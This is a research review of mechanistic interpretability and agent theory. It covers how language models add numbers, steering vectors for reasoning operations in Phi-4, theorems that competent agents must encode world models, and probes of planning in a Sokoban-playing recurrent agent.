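Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models with six to eight billion parameters add two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J solved 80.5 per cent of the 10,000 problems, Pythia-6.9B solved 77.2 per cent and Llama3.1-8B solved 98.0 per cent. In all three, the vector for a number *a* combined a straight line with several circles, and they modelled it with nine quantities:

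a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so this shape is called a generalised helix. Addition then becomes rotation, as in the clock algorithm. In 36 + 59, for example, 36 lies six tenths of a turn from zero on the circle with period 10, and 59 lies nine tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, which is the position of numbers ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, 0.36 and 0.59 of a turn add up to 0.95. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on this circle, so a slightly inaccurate angle could give 94 or 96, but the circles with shorter periods rule these out. The straight line separates 95 from 195.

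The small networks trained on modular addition used different frequencies depending on their starting weights. In GPT-J, the periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out, which all divide 10. The model seems to have learned decimal notation, a stable structure of its data, from text alone. The period of 100 is less certain, because Kantamneni and Tegmark chose it partly by assuming that numbers are written in base ten.

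To test whether GPT-J used the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a problem such as 20 + 59, replaced the vector for 20 with the fitted helix for 36, and measured how much the score for 95 rose. The helix raised it by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 for the model's actual vector for 36 and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect. Attention in layers 9 to 14 mostly copied the two helices to the last token, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 built a helix for the sum, and the MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turned it into an answer. But they could not isolate the step that combines two helices into one, so GPT-J's use of trigonometric identities remains a hypothesis.

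In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two versions of Llama 3, and reached a different conclusion. They examined single units in the MLPs and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for each arithmetic operation. One of these units is active when the result lies between 150 and 180, as in 226 − 68, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to simpler patterns, such as an even first number. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

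Each rule is weak, but several together can pick out one answer. Suppose one rule favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results ending in 8, and a third favours results from 130 to 165. Only 158 satisfies all three. Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important units for each operation in Llama3-8B to rules of this kind. When they silenced all the units for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95 per cent. Accuracy on other problems fell less.

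These two accounts can be reconciled. For example, a unit that receives cos(2π(a + b − 5)/10) and becomes active only when this value exceeds 0.9 would respond only to sums ending in 5, since sums ending in 4 or 6 reach only 0.81. Its activity would follow a rule about last digits, even though its input depends on the sum's position on a circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the inputs of 4,587 important units in GPT-J with waves and straight lines in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. The fitted values gave roughly 75 per cent of the performance of the real ones.

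The accounts differ on whether one general operation or many separate rules produce the sum, and neither study settles this. Nikankin and colleagues contrast the models' mistakes with the reliability of a true algorithm, but a rotation with inaccurate angles would also make mistakes. Either account could also explain their finding that problems the model got wrong had more relevant rules than those it got right, but that those rules gave the correct answer slightly less support in total.

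The helix also describes some operations better than others. For integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, it restored less of the model's behaviour than a general-purpose summary of the activations with the same number of dimensions. Both studies also used models that store each of these numbers as a single token. A model that splits numbers into digits needs further steps to combine them.

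Pythia-6.9B built up its final set of rules gradually, whereas the rotation algorithm in grokking appears to emerge suddenly. Nikankin and colleagues followed the model from step 23,000 of training, the first checkpoint with good arithmetic, to step 143,000. They found no earlier mechanism that the rules replaced, and at every checkpoint, silencing 25 relevant units per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

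### An addition feature outside arithmetic

Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45 per cent of the units important for each arithmetic operation were unique to it, while the rest also mattered for at least one other operation. The evidence for reuse would be stronger if the same units also worked in contexts that do not look like arithmetic exercises.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They described this computation in terms of features, components of the activations that respond to recognisable patterns. A review of the paper describes a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. It is active for 36 + 59, and also when the model works out the year of a citation or fills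 in a value in a spreadsheet.

The reviewer compares this to memorising multiplication tables, but a memorised entry can serve as a primitive in a general procedure. A table for adding last digits needs only 100 entries and works for numbers of any length, and the addition that children learn at school relies on such a table. The feature is active in a range of contexts, which is better evidence for the reuse claim than the overlap between arithmetic operations, although activity alone does not show that the answer depends on the feature in every context.

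Anthropic also reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. This could mean that larger models reuse more of their parts. However, Jermyn and Gurnee later found, in *Features & In-context learning*, that the measured overlap between translations increases with the length of the text. One explanation they consider is that weakly or spuriously active features, unrelated to the meaning, dominate the measure.

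### Building a primitive vector

Models add two numbers in a single output step, but they write out long chains of reasoning for harder problems. Lippl and colleagues looked for the operations behind these chains in Phi-4, Phi-4-Reasoning (a version of Phi-4 trained further for reasoning), and Llama-3-8B. These models date from 2024 and 2025 and are small compared with the leading models of 2026, which may organise their reasoning differently.

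The four main tasks were the travelling salesperson problem, 3-SAT (deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together), problems from AIME (an American mathematics competition), and finding the shortest path between two nodes of a branching graph with up to 127 nodes.

A prompt from the first task gives the distances between six cities. A nearest-neighbour tour goes to the closest unvisited city at every step. Starting from city 0, this gives the tour 0–5–4–1–3–2–0, with a length of 37 + 26 + 28 + 27 + 32 + 45 = 195, the shortest possible. Starting from city 1, it gives a tour of length 211, so the rule is a useful first guess that a careful solver would then check.

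To obtain a vector for an operation such as this, Lippl and colleagues proceeded in five steps.

1. They ran written solutions through Phi-4 and recorded the residual stream at layer 17 for every token. An algorithm called k-means then sorted these activations into 50 clusters, each containing activations close to a common centre.
2. They labelled the clusters by reading the tokens in each one and the text around them. GPT-4o, another language model, labelled them independently and largely agreed. One cluster occurred where the text picked the closest city, and another occurred just before a new tour.
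3. They selected 35 of Phi-4's 1,600 attention heads, the units that make up its attention layers. These were the heads with the largest effect on six simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital. For each cluster, they averaged the output of every selected head over all the cluster's tokens, then averaged over the heads. The result is the primitive vector *v*.
4. While the model wrote a solution, they added this vector to the residual stream with strength α:

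 h ← h + αv

5. They counted "behavioural hallmarks" in the text, such as the share of tours that follow the nearest-neighbour rule or the number of words to do with checking.

Of the 46 clusters that Lippl and colleagues labelled in Phi-4-Reasoning's solutions to the travelling salesperson problem, a language model judged eight to be mainly linguistic, with roles such as punctuation or names, rather than operations. The others tended to follow one another in regular patterns. Most transitions took place within larger groups of clusters, such as those for generating a tour or adding up distances, and the solutions cycled through these groups repeatedly.

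### Operation or vocabulary

Each hallmark responded most strongly to a vector with a related label. This is encouraging, but a vector might increase the number of checking words without making the model check anything. Lippl and colleagues ran two controls for this. In the first, they added each vector at the end of the residual stream, where it can only make certain tokens more likely, and subtracted the resulting effect from its original effect. In the second, they built substitute vectors from the 100 tokens that each original vector promoted most. The table shows the changes relative to the model without an added vector.

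| Vector | Hallmark | Full effect | After subtracting the effect on tokens | Substitute vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Share of nearest-neighbour tours | +56.1% | +33.2% | +21.1% |
| Generate path | Number of different tours | +143.9% | +73.9% | +62.0% |
| Compute distance | Position of first distance calculation | −86.5% | −44.8% | −71.9% |
| Final answer | Position of final answer | −81.5% | −63.5% | −16.2% |
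| Compare or verify | Number of comparison words | +1,103.7% | +1,059.8% | +2,458.5% |
| Compare or verify 2 | Number of verification words | +706.5% | +516.3% | +71.7% |

A negative change in position means the step came earlier. For the final answer, the substitute had only a small part of the original vector's effect, so the vector must contain more than a list of likely words. The nearest-neighbour and path vectors also had considerably larger effects than their substitutes. For comparison words, the substitute had more than twice the original's effect, so vocabulary alone can explain the largest number in the table.

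The full effects were also measured at the best layer and strength for each combination of vector and hallmark, chosen from six layers and a range of strengths. When Lippl and colleagues instead kept each vector at the layer and strength that suited its own hallmark, the side effects were large. The nearest-neighbour vector was fairly selective and reduced the number of different tours by only 4.2 per cent, but the distance vector reduced it by 100 per cent. Both comparison vectors reduced it by more than 95 per cent, even as they made the model use many more words of comparison.

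None of the six hallmarks measures whether the model finds a shorter tour. When the researchers added vectors from the start of a solution, they stopped the model after 500 tokens, often too few for a complete answer. These experiments show that the vectors change how the model approaches the problem, but not that they help the model solve it.

Other tests by Lippl and colleagues are better evidence of an operation because the right answer changes with the input. They took vectors from a simple task, naming the first or last node of a path, and added them while Phi-4 was solving the travelling salesperson problem, just after it had written a tour. The first-node vector made the model more likely to mention the tour's first city next, and the last-node vector did the same for the last city. A vector that only favoured certain words couldn't do this, because the first and last cities vary between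 tours. The vectors must affect how the model selects from the text, although they may only trigger an operation that other parts of the model carry out.

The researchers also tried to combine two operations in Llama-3-8B. They took one vector from a task of finding the last node of a path and another from a task of choosing the node with the higher reward, then tested the sum of the vectors on a task that required both operations. For example, one path ends in A, with a reward of 65, and another ends in V, with a reward of 15. The correct answer is A, even though the prompt also lists a node Y, with a reward of 75, because Y is not at the end of either path. With the summed vector added, the model did as well without worked examples as it normally did with them. The effect was weaker in Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning. This supports the idea that operations can combine, but it does not show that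 the model would find this combination by itself, because the researchers chose the vectors and added them together.

The transfer from competition mathematics is harder to interpret. Lippl and colleagues added vectors from AIME solutions, including ones labelled "spatial reasoning" and "plan final answer", while Phi-4 worked on the travelling salesperson problem. The model then produced more tours, and a higher share of them were nearest-neighbour tours. It isn't obvious why planning a final answer should lead a model to visit the closest city. The same result could come from a more general shift towards the way Phi-4-Reasoning writes, with many attempts and a standard first guess.

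### What reasoning training changes

When given the travelling salesperson problem, Phi-4 either set out to try every possible tour or guessed a tour and did not improve it. Phi-4-Reasoning usually began with the nearest-neighbour tour from city 0 and then made changes to shorten it. Its reasoning training had not included this problem.

Lippl and colleagues compared the models by the share of tokens in each cluster. If a cluster accounts for a share *f* of one model's tokens and *g* of the other's, its contribution to the difference is

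(f − g)² / (f + g)

The clusters that were more common in Phi-4-Reasoning than in Phi-4 included checking, recalling the instructions and planning the final answer. On 3-SAT, Phi-4-Reasoning tended to explore what follows if a whole condition is true, whereas Phi-4 more often set single variables to true or false. On the graph task, Phi-4 made more use of breadth-first search, which explores all nearby nodes before moving further away.

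All these clusters came from Phi-4's activations, even for text written by Phi-4-Reasoning, so the comparison shows how the two models' writing differs as Phi-4 represents it. It gives little direct evidence of a change in internal computation. The added vectors are better evidence, because they made Phi-4 behave more like Phi-4-Reasoning without changing its weights. This suggests that Phi-4 could already carry out some of these steps and that further training made it use them more often.

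Either model may be imitating a known procedure rather than using one it discovered, much like a network trained on the intermediate steps of an algorithm. Text written by people contains explanations of the nearest-neighbour rule, worked examples and computer programs that carry it out. Lippl and colleagues note that the models may be drawing on similar examples from training. By this report's standard of spontaneity, the number helix is the stronger case, since people rarely describe sums as rotations on four circles.

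### Closure and next primitive prediction

Momennejad and Raileanu offer a formal framework for describing what a small set of reusable operations could produce, if models do contain them. They start with a finite set of primitives *P* and a set of composition operators *C*, such as sequencing, branching and repetition. The closure L(P, C) is everything that can result from repeatedly applying the operators to the primitives. Their example from mathematics is the natural numbers, which we can generate from 0 by repeatedly adding one.

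For the travelling salesperson problem, *P* might contain operations for computing a distance, comparing two distances and adding a city to the tour. With sequence and repetition, these three operations are enough to build the nearest-neighbour rule, which computes the distance to each remaining city, finds the smallest by comparison, adds that city to the tour, and repeats until no cities are left. The same operations can also build many other procedures, most of which are useless.

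An infinite closure is therefore easy to obtain, and Momennejad and Raileanu do not treat its size as a sign of intelligence. They add a parsimony constraint, which requires the smallest set of primitives that can reconstruct all the successful solutions. Under this constraint, a recurring sequence can become a higher-level primitive. For example, a three-step sequence that occurs ten times takes 30 symbols to write out in full, but only 13 if it is stored once and referred to ten times. If the sequence occurs only once, storing it and referring to it takes 4 symbols instead of 3. Which operations count as primitives therefore depends on how often the tasks use them.

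They also propose a way to train models, called next primitive prediction. Language models learn to predict the next token, whereas this model would learn to predict the next primitive *p* and the operator *c* that connects it to the previous steps. The loss is

L = −log P(pₜ₊₁, cₜ₊₁ | p₁…pₜ, c₁…cₜ, W)

where *W* describes the environment. With natural logarithms, a model that gives the correct next step a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39, and one that gives it 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. A further penalty would apply whenever the model used a complicated, specialised operation where a combination of existing primitives would have worked.

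The proposal includes several possible measures of success. One counts how often a primitive appears in different families of tasks. Another tests a model on solutions with more steps than any in training. A third keeps the set of primitives fixed and changes the environment, to see whether the model can adapt by rearranging them. Unlike earlier systems that build libraries of program fragments, the framework requires a primitive from one kind of task to do the same job in an unrelated kind.

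Momennejad and Raileanu report no experiments with this training objective or these measures. Their case studies from physics, neuroscience, collective behaviour and evolution show that one can describe many systems as combinations of a few parts. The direct evidence from language models comes mostly from Lippl and colleagues, who found transfer from AIME to the travelling salesperson problem. Momennejad and Raileanu's paper reverses the direction of that transfer. One of its propositions holds that the objective favours solutions built from shared parts if training already enforces a preference for reusing a minimal set. This result depends mostly on that condition, and whether there is a practical way for training to meet it is an open question.

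Another problem is that calculating the loss requires first dividing each solution into primitives and operators. The proposal is to extract these from successful solutions and keep revising the set, but if the extraction picks out punctuation or habits of phrasing, the model will learn to predict those. If the method works, it will show that networks benefit from being trained on primitives. It will be weaker evidence about whether they find primitives under an ordinary objective, because this loss explicitly trains them to predict primitives.

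## What competence requires an agent to encode about a stable environment

Most of the evidence so far comes from examining the internals of trained networks to see what they compute. Another approach for agents is to prove that any agent that performs well enough must encode certain facts about its environment, whatever its design or training.

In 1970, Conant and Ashby published the good regulator theorem in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that keeps a system under control, such as a thermostat. Richens and colleagues argue that the theorem proves much less than the title suggests. Under several strong assumptions, it shows that a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, meaning it always responds to the same state in the same way. Conant and Ashby interpreted this policy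 as a model of the system. But such a policy could take the same action in every state, in which case it would hardly model the system.

Richens and colleagues proved that an agent must learn a world model if it is competent at enough goals that take several steps. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued instead that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise from direct interaction with it, without internal representations. Model-free agents that do well on many tasks seem to support Brooks, but the proof applies to them too.

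### Goals, failure rates and the error bound

The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent observes the state fully, it can eventually get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or at any later time. A longer goal is a list of such subgoals in a fixed order, and its depth is the number of subgoals. A goal can also offer alternatives. In an example from the paper, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a series of actions that must all succeed, or find an engineer and report the fault. The robot should look for the engineer if the repair is likely to fail, so to choose well it needs some information about how likely each alternative is to succeed. The proof uses this requirement.

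The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It has a failure rate δ, and for every goal of depth up to *n*,

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(best possible agent succeeds)

If the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent must succeed at least 60 per cent of the time. For any deterministic agent that meets this condition with *n* > 1, we can calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability *P* from the policy alone, with an error of at most

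|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0, the bound is 0.1 at n = 51 and 0.01 at n = 5,001, so ten times the accuracy takes about a hundred times the depth. When δ is small and *n* is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but its error is still at most 0.1 at n = 501. Even a poor agent must therefore encode an accurate model if it stays within its δ on long enough goals.

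The guarantee is weaker for rare events. For P = 0.01 and δ = 0, the bound at n = 51 is 0.02, twice the probability, so an agent with goals of this length could treat the event as impossible. Agents with short goals therefore need to encode only the more common transitions.

### Reading probabilities from choices

The proof consists of a procedure for extracting the model. Suppose we want to know how likely action *a* in state *s* is to lead to state *s′*. We ask the agent to return to *s* and take action *a* a total of *m* times, and we give it two ways to succeed:

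- begin with action *a*, then reach *s′* in at most *k* of the *m* trials
- begin with a different action *b*, then reach *s′* in more than *k* of the *m* trials.

The agent's first action commits it to one of these. It can always return to *s* eventually, so its chance of success depends only on the outcomes of the trials. The table gives these chances for ten trials when the true probability is 0.3.

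| *k* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most *k* successes | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| More than *k* successes | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The best possible agent bets on "more than *k*" for *k* up to 2 and on "at most *k*" from 3 onwards. The switch at 3 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.3. An agent with δ = 0.4 can choose the worse alternative only if its chance of success is at least 60 per cent of the better one's. It could therefore switch at 2 or 3, but not at 1 or 4, so the estimate would be 0.2 or 0.3. More trials give a finer estimate but require deeper goals. Each trial adds two subgoals and the opening action adds one, so a goal with ten trials has a depth of 21.

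Repeating this for every combination of state, action and outcome recovers the whole model. The procedure needs only the agent's choices, not the activations that a probe needs, and it works for every agent and environment that meet the assumptions. The agent doesn't have to be competent at every goal of depth *n*, because the proof uses only a small set of these either-or goals.

Older results in decision theory, such as Savage's 1954 theorem, also infer beliefs from choices. They show that an agent with consistent preferences behaves as if it held certain beliefs, but those beliefs may be false. Richens and colleagues recover the true probabilities because they assume that the agent succeeds in the real environment. If we assume only that the agent does well according to its own model, the same procedure returns that model, whether or not it is correct.

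Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. Their theorem is about what a competent agent contains and doesn't show that any particular kind of training will produce such an agent.

### A test on agents that break the assumptions

Richens and colleagues tried the extraction in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 random steps.

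All the agents failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The extracted probabilities were still fairly accurate. With goals of depth 50, the mean error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. The researchers also measured how deep goals could get before an agent's average regret exceeded 0.04. As this depth *n* increased, the mean error fell roughly as n^(−1/2), the same rate as the theorem's bound.

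Asking about deeper goals reduced the error only up to a point. For the agents with the most training, the error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.034 at depth 50, but only to 0.031 at depth 600, probably because the agents' own knowledge was limited. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times. If an outcome has a probability of 0.2, its frequency in 100 tries will differ from 0.2 by about 0.03 on average.

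These agents were model-based, meaning they estimated transition probabilities from experience and used them to choose actions. The extraction procedure had no access to those estimates, so the experiment is good evidence that choices alone can reveal an agent's model, even when the agent breaks the theorem's assumptions. Because these agents had a model by design, the experiment isn't evidence that model-free agents learn world models.

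### Agents concerned only with the next step

The error bound is useless for goals of depth 1 because it requires dividing by zero. Richens and colleagues proved separately that an agent whose goals all concern the next state can be optimal even if its policy contains no information about any transition probability, so this limit is not just a weakness of the method.

Such an agent only needs to know which action is best for each set of target states. Suppose two buttons are equally likely to turn on a lamp. Pressing either one is optimal whether it works 1 per cent of the time or 99 per cent, so the probability can't be inferred from the agent's choice. The agent might still have learned the probability, but it doesn't need it to succeed.

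A stable environment therefore makes a world model necessary only if the agent's goals extend over several steps. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) connects this to the flaw in the good regulator theorem. A constant policy can be enough for immediate control, but it fails when the agent has to coordinate several steps.

### Random choices and hidden states

Many trained agents choose their actions partly at random, and few see the whole state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

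Randomness makes extraction harder. An agent could toss a coin to choose between the alternatives in an either-or goal. Their chances of success add up to 1, so it would succeed half the time. Its failure rate would be at most 0.5, but nothing could be learned from its choices. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be below 0.5. The error then still falls with the square root of the number of trials, but the bound is looser. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.4 and a depth of 51, the bound is about 0.28, compared with 0.13 for a deterministic agent.

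Cifuentes also found that much simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. The original goals cover every possible order of successes and failures, and the number of orders grows exponentially with the number of trials. Each new goal offers a choice between two sequences, a run of successes and a run of failures. If the true probability is 0.3, the best agent prefers one success (0.30) to four failures in a row (0.24), but prefers three failures in a row (0.34) to one success. These two choices show that the probability lies between 0.276 and 0.318. In general, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than 1/√n.

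The result for hidden states is more surprising. According to the theorem, an agent that receives only partial observations must still encode the transition probabilities, even if every state looks the same to it. This is because the goals have no time limit. An agent that moves at random will eventually reach state *s* and take action *a* as often as the goal requires, so it needs knowledge only for its first choice, when it decides which alternative is more likely.

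This result depends heavily on how we define the goals. The goals refer to the true states, so the agent may achieve one without being able to tell. Cifuentes points out that the result can fail when goals refer to observations instead. If all states look the same, an agent can be optimal for such goals without knowing any transition probabilities. The result might also fail if delays were penalized, because moving at random would no longer be optimal.

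### What an agent has to remember

Nayebi handles hidden states differently, using bets on what the agent will observe as goals. Each test specifies a sequence of actions and an event, such as seeing a door after turning left twice. The agent bets on whether the event will occur, then carries out the actions. The theorems assume that the agent has low average regret over these tests, which is a weaker condition than a limit on its failure rate for every goal.

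Suppose the event's probability differs from 0.5 by a margin *g*, and the agent makes the worse bet with probability *w*. Its regret, as a share of the best possible success rate, is then

w · 4g / (1 + 2g)

For an event with a probability of 0.8, the margin is 0.3 and the fraction is 0.75. An agent that bets wrong a tenth of the time has a regret of 0.075. For an event with a probability of 0.5, the regret is zero whichever way the agent bets. Low regret therefore requires good predictions only for events that are clearly likely or unlikely.

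When the agent sees the full state, this reasoning also recovers the transition probabilities, but less precisely. Nayebi bounds the average error by a term that shrinks as the number of trials grows, plus a term that depends only on the average regret. If the average regret is 0.05, the bound stays above 0.05 no matter how long the goals become. Under the stricter assumption that Richens and colleagues make, longer goals can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero.

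With hidden states, simple bets reveal even less. Nayebi describes two environments in which a hidden variable determines all later observations. Its more common value might have a probability of 0.6 in one and 0.9 in the other. The best bet on every test is the same in both, so no series of bets can distinguish them. To recover the probabilities, we also have to let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds. With *K* evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of δ̄, the mean squared error is at most

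2δ̄ + 1/(4K²)

The typical error is at most 0.05 with ten lotteries and no regret, but could be as high as 0.5 with a single lottery at even odds.

The same reasoning shows when an agent needs memory. Suppose a robot in an empty corridor has just passed either a red door or a green one. Turning left leads to the charger with probability 0.8 if the door was red and 0.2 if it was green. The corridor looks the same in both cases, so if the robot's memory doesn't distinguish them, it must bet the same way in both, and its average regret is 0.375. An agent with lower regret on this test must have kept some record of the door. In general, if a share *q* of the tests depend on a distinction like this that the agent's memory has lost, its average regret is at least *q*/2 times the fraction in the formula above, where *g* is the smallest margin in those tests.

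The theorem therefore requires memory only when some pairs of histories end in the same observation but call for opposite, fairly confident bets, and the tests include those bets often enough. It doesn't require an agent to remember anything the tests don't cover.

Nayebi's claim about modularity also assumes that the tests fall into separate blocks, such as navigation tests and tests about other agents. If the conditions for memory hold within each block, an agent with low regret has to keep the distinctions that each block requires. The guarantee is weaker for rare blocks, because the agent can do badly on them without raising its average regret much. With an average regret of 0.01 and a margin of 0.3, the share of tests that expose lost distinctions is at most about 5 per cent in a block that makes up half of all tests. In a block that makes up 1 per cent of all tests, the bound exceeds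 100 per cent, so it provides no guarantee.

Nayebi calls this "informational modularity", but it doesn't imply that the network has separate parts for separate jobs. The theorem requires a memory to contain the information for every block, but not to arrange it in any particular way. For example, the small network whose hidden units compute *x* + *y* and *x* − *y* keeps everything needed for tests about *x* and tests about *y*, but neither hidden unit is specific to one set of tests.

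Nayebi also proves a result about two agents evaluated on the same tests. If both agents' regret approaches zero and neither agent's memory makes more distinctions than the tests require, the two memories must divide up histories in the same way. The agents may use different internal codes, but we could translate between them. This might help explain why separately trained networks sometimes develop similar representations. However, the proof assumes that neither memory makes unnecessary distinctions, and training with an ordinary loss doesn't ensure this.

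### When the rules change

The theorem of Richens and colleagues depends on stable transition rules because its proof treats all the trials in a goal as draws with the same probability. Suppose the probability is 0.3 for the first five trials and 0.7 for the next five. An agent that foresees the change will switch bets at 5 out of 10, which gives an estimate of 0.5, a value the probability never had. An agent that doesn't foresee the change may fail too often to meet the theorem's conditions.

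We can sometimes restore stability by describing the environment differently. If a building's lifts run more slowly at night, the transition rules change with the time of day, but they become fixed once we include the time in the state. This works only if the changes follow a pattern and the agent can observe where it is in that pattern. Richens and colleagues note that when an agent can't learn the rules well enough in advance, its success at long goals isn't guaranteed and it will have to keep learning as it acts.

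Among these results, Nayebi's theorem on shifting regimes comes closest to covering drift. An environment may operate under different hidden conditions, or regimes, that call for opposite bets on the same test. If the agent's history indicates the current regime, low regret requires its memory to keep that information wherever it affects the bet. But the regimes all belong to a larger environment with fixed rules. The theorem therefore applies when an agent has to recognise which of several sets of rules is in force, but not when the rules change in ways its history doesn't indicate.

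In 2024, Richens and Everitt proved a related theorem about changes to the environment. As Richens and colleagues describe it, an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of such changes must have learned a causal model, which contains more than the transition probabilities. Suppose that after a certain action, a pump and a warning light both turn on half of the time and both stay off the other half. The pump may turn on the light, or the light's circuit may start the pump. An agent pursuing goals in this environment doesn't need to know which, because the transition probabilities are the same either way. But suppose someone disconnects the pump so that it stays off. The light will stay off too if the pump controls it, but will still turn on half of the time if the light's circuit controls the pump. To adapt to this change without further experience, the agent needs to know which causes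 which.

Adapting to new environments therefore takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. The transition probabilities contain some causal information, since they specify what is likely to follow each of the agent's actions. But Nayebi shows that they don't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons, and a hidden coin toss decides whether a lamp turns on. In one environment, heads turns on the lamp whichever button the agent presses. In another, heads turns it on if the agent presses the first button, and tails turns it on if the agent presses the second. Each button turns on the lamp half of the time in both environments, so the transition probabilities are identical. But if the agent pressed the first button and the lamp turned on, pressing the second instead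 would have turned it on only in the first environment.

### A table or an algorithm

The environment in the experiment had 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. An agent could meet the theorem's requirements by storing them all in a table. A randomly generated environment may not have a much shorter description, but environments with more structure often do. For example, a grid of 100 by 100 squares with four possible moves has 40,000 combinations of position and move. An agent could store the result of each one, or it could learn that moving right adds one to the horizontal position, along with similar rules for the other directions and the edges. The theorem applies equally to both agents. It assumes the agent is already competent everywhere, so it doesn't address whether the agent could apply what it learned in one part of the grid to another.

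An agent might not even store the transition probabilities as a table. With 25 trials for each transition, the procedure of Richens and colleagues uses about 25 either-or goals for each of the 2,000 probabilities, or 50,000 in total. An agent could store its first action for each of these goals, along with 400 moves for getting from any state to any other. We could then calculate the transition probabilities from its choices, even though no part of the agent would represent them directly. It would contain a world model in the sense of the theorem, since its policy determines the probabilities. But it would select its actions by looking up stored answers, much like a network that has memorised its training examples.

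Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so no agent of realistic size could store a separate answer for each one. An agent that could handle all of them would have to calculate its answers from something smaller, and a model of the transitions is the obvious candidate. This argument depends on the agent's limited size, which the theorem leaves out. Modules likewise depended on constraints on the network as well as on the environment.

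Richens and colleagues also state that their theorem doesn't show how an agent uses its world model, or whether it uses the model to plan. One agent might compare possible futures before acting, while another has learned its responses through long training. If they have the same policy, they make the same choice for every either-or goal, so we can tell them apart only by examining the computation that produces their choices.

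## Planning learned by reinforcement-learning agents without a built-in model

To find out whether model-free agents can learn to plan, researchers have examined the internal computation of agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse.

### Why Sokoban rewards looking ahead

Researchers usually train agents on levels with an 8-by-8 playing area that contains walls, four boxes and four targets. The player moves up, down, left or right and has to get every box onto a target. Moving into a box pushes it one square in the same direction if the square beyond is free. The player cannot pull boxes.

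These rules are local and never change. Whether a push works depends on three squares in a line: the player's, the box's and the one beyond. The same rule holds everywhere on the board and in all levels, which differ only in layout.

Many pushes are also irreversible. A box in a corner can never leave it. A box against an outer wall can only move along it, because the player would have to stand inside the wall to push the box away. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained an agent that lost 0.1 points for every step, gained 1 for putting a box on a target, lost 1 for taking it off and gained 10 for finishing the level. One careless push can make the level unsolvable and so lose the agent the 10 points for finishing, which equals the penalty for 100 steps. An agent that works out a whole route before its first push therefore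 has a large advantage over one that pushes the nearest box towards the nearest target.

### A network shaped like the board

Guez and colleagues introduced the agent in 2019 and called it a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its main part is a stack of three recurrent layers, each an LSTM that uses convolutions in place of ordinary connections. A convolution applies the same small set of weights, called a kernel, at every square of a grid. Here each kernel covers a square and its eight neighbours.

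Each layer stores 32 numbers for each square, so its memory consists of 32 board-shaped grids, called channels. Before each move, the agent runs the three layers three times, which makes nine layers of computation in sequence. Each run of the three layers is called a tick. The memory carries over to the next move.

The agent is model-free but behaves as if it plans. It rivals agents such as MuZero, which searches possible futures with an explicit learned model, and it solves more levels when it has extra time to compute.

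A large collection of rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour as planning. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore call an agent a planner only if it forms plans, it evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and the plans influence what it does.

### Plans that a probe can read

Bush and colleagues first trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each prediction has five possible values, the four directions and "never". The correct values depend on the rest of the episode, so the researchers let the agent play to the end and then labelled the earlier boards.

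The probe for a single square took as input only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square, so it had just 160 weights. It did far better than a probe trained on the board itself, so the agent had already computed most of what the probe decoded. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input helped very little, which shows that the agent stores its plans for a square at that square's own position in memory.

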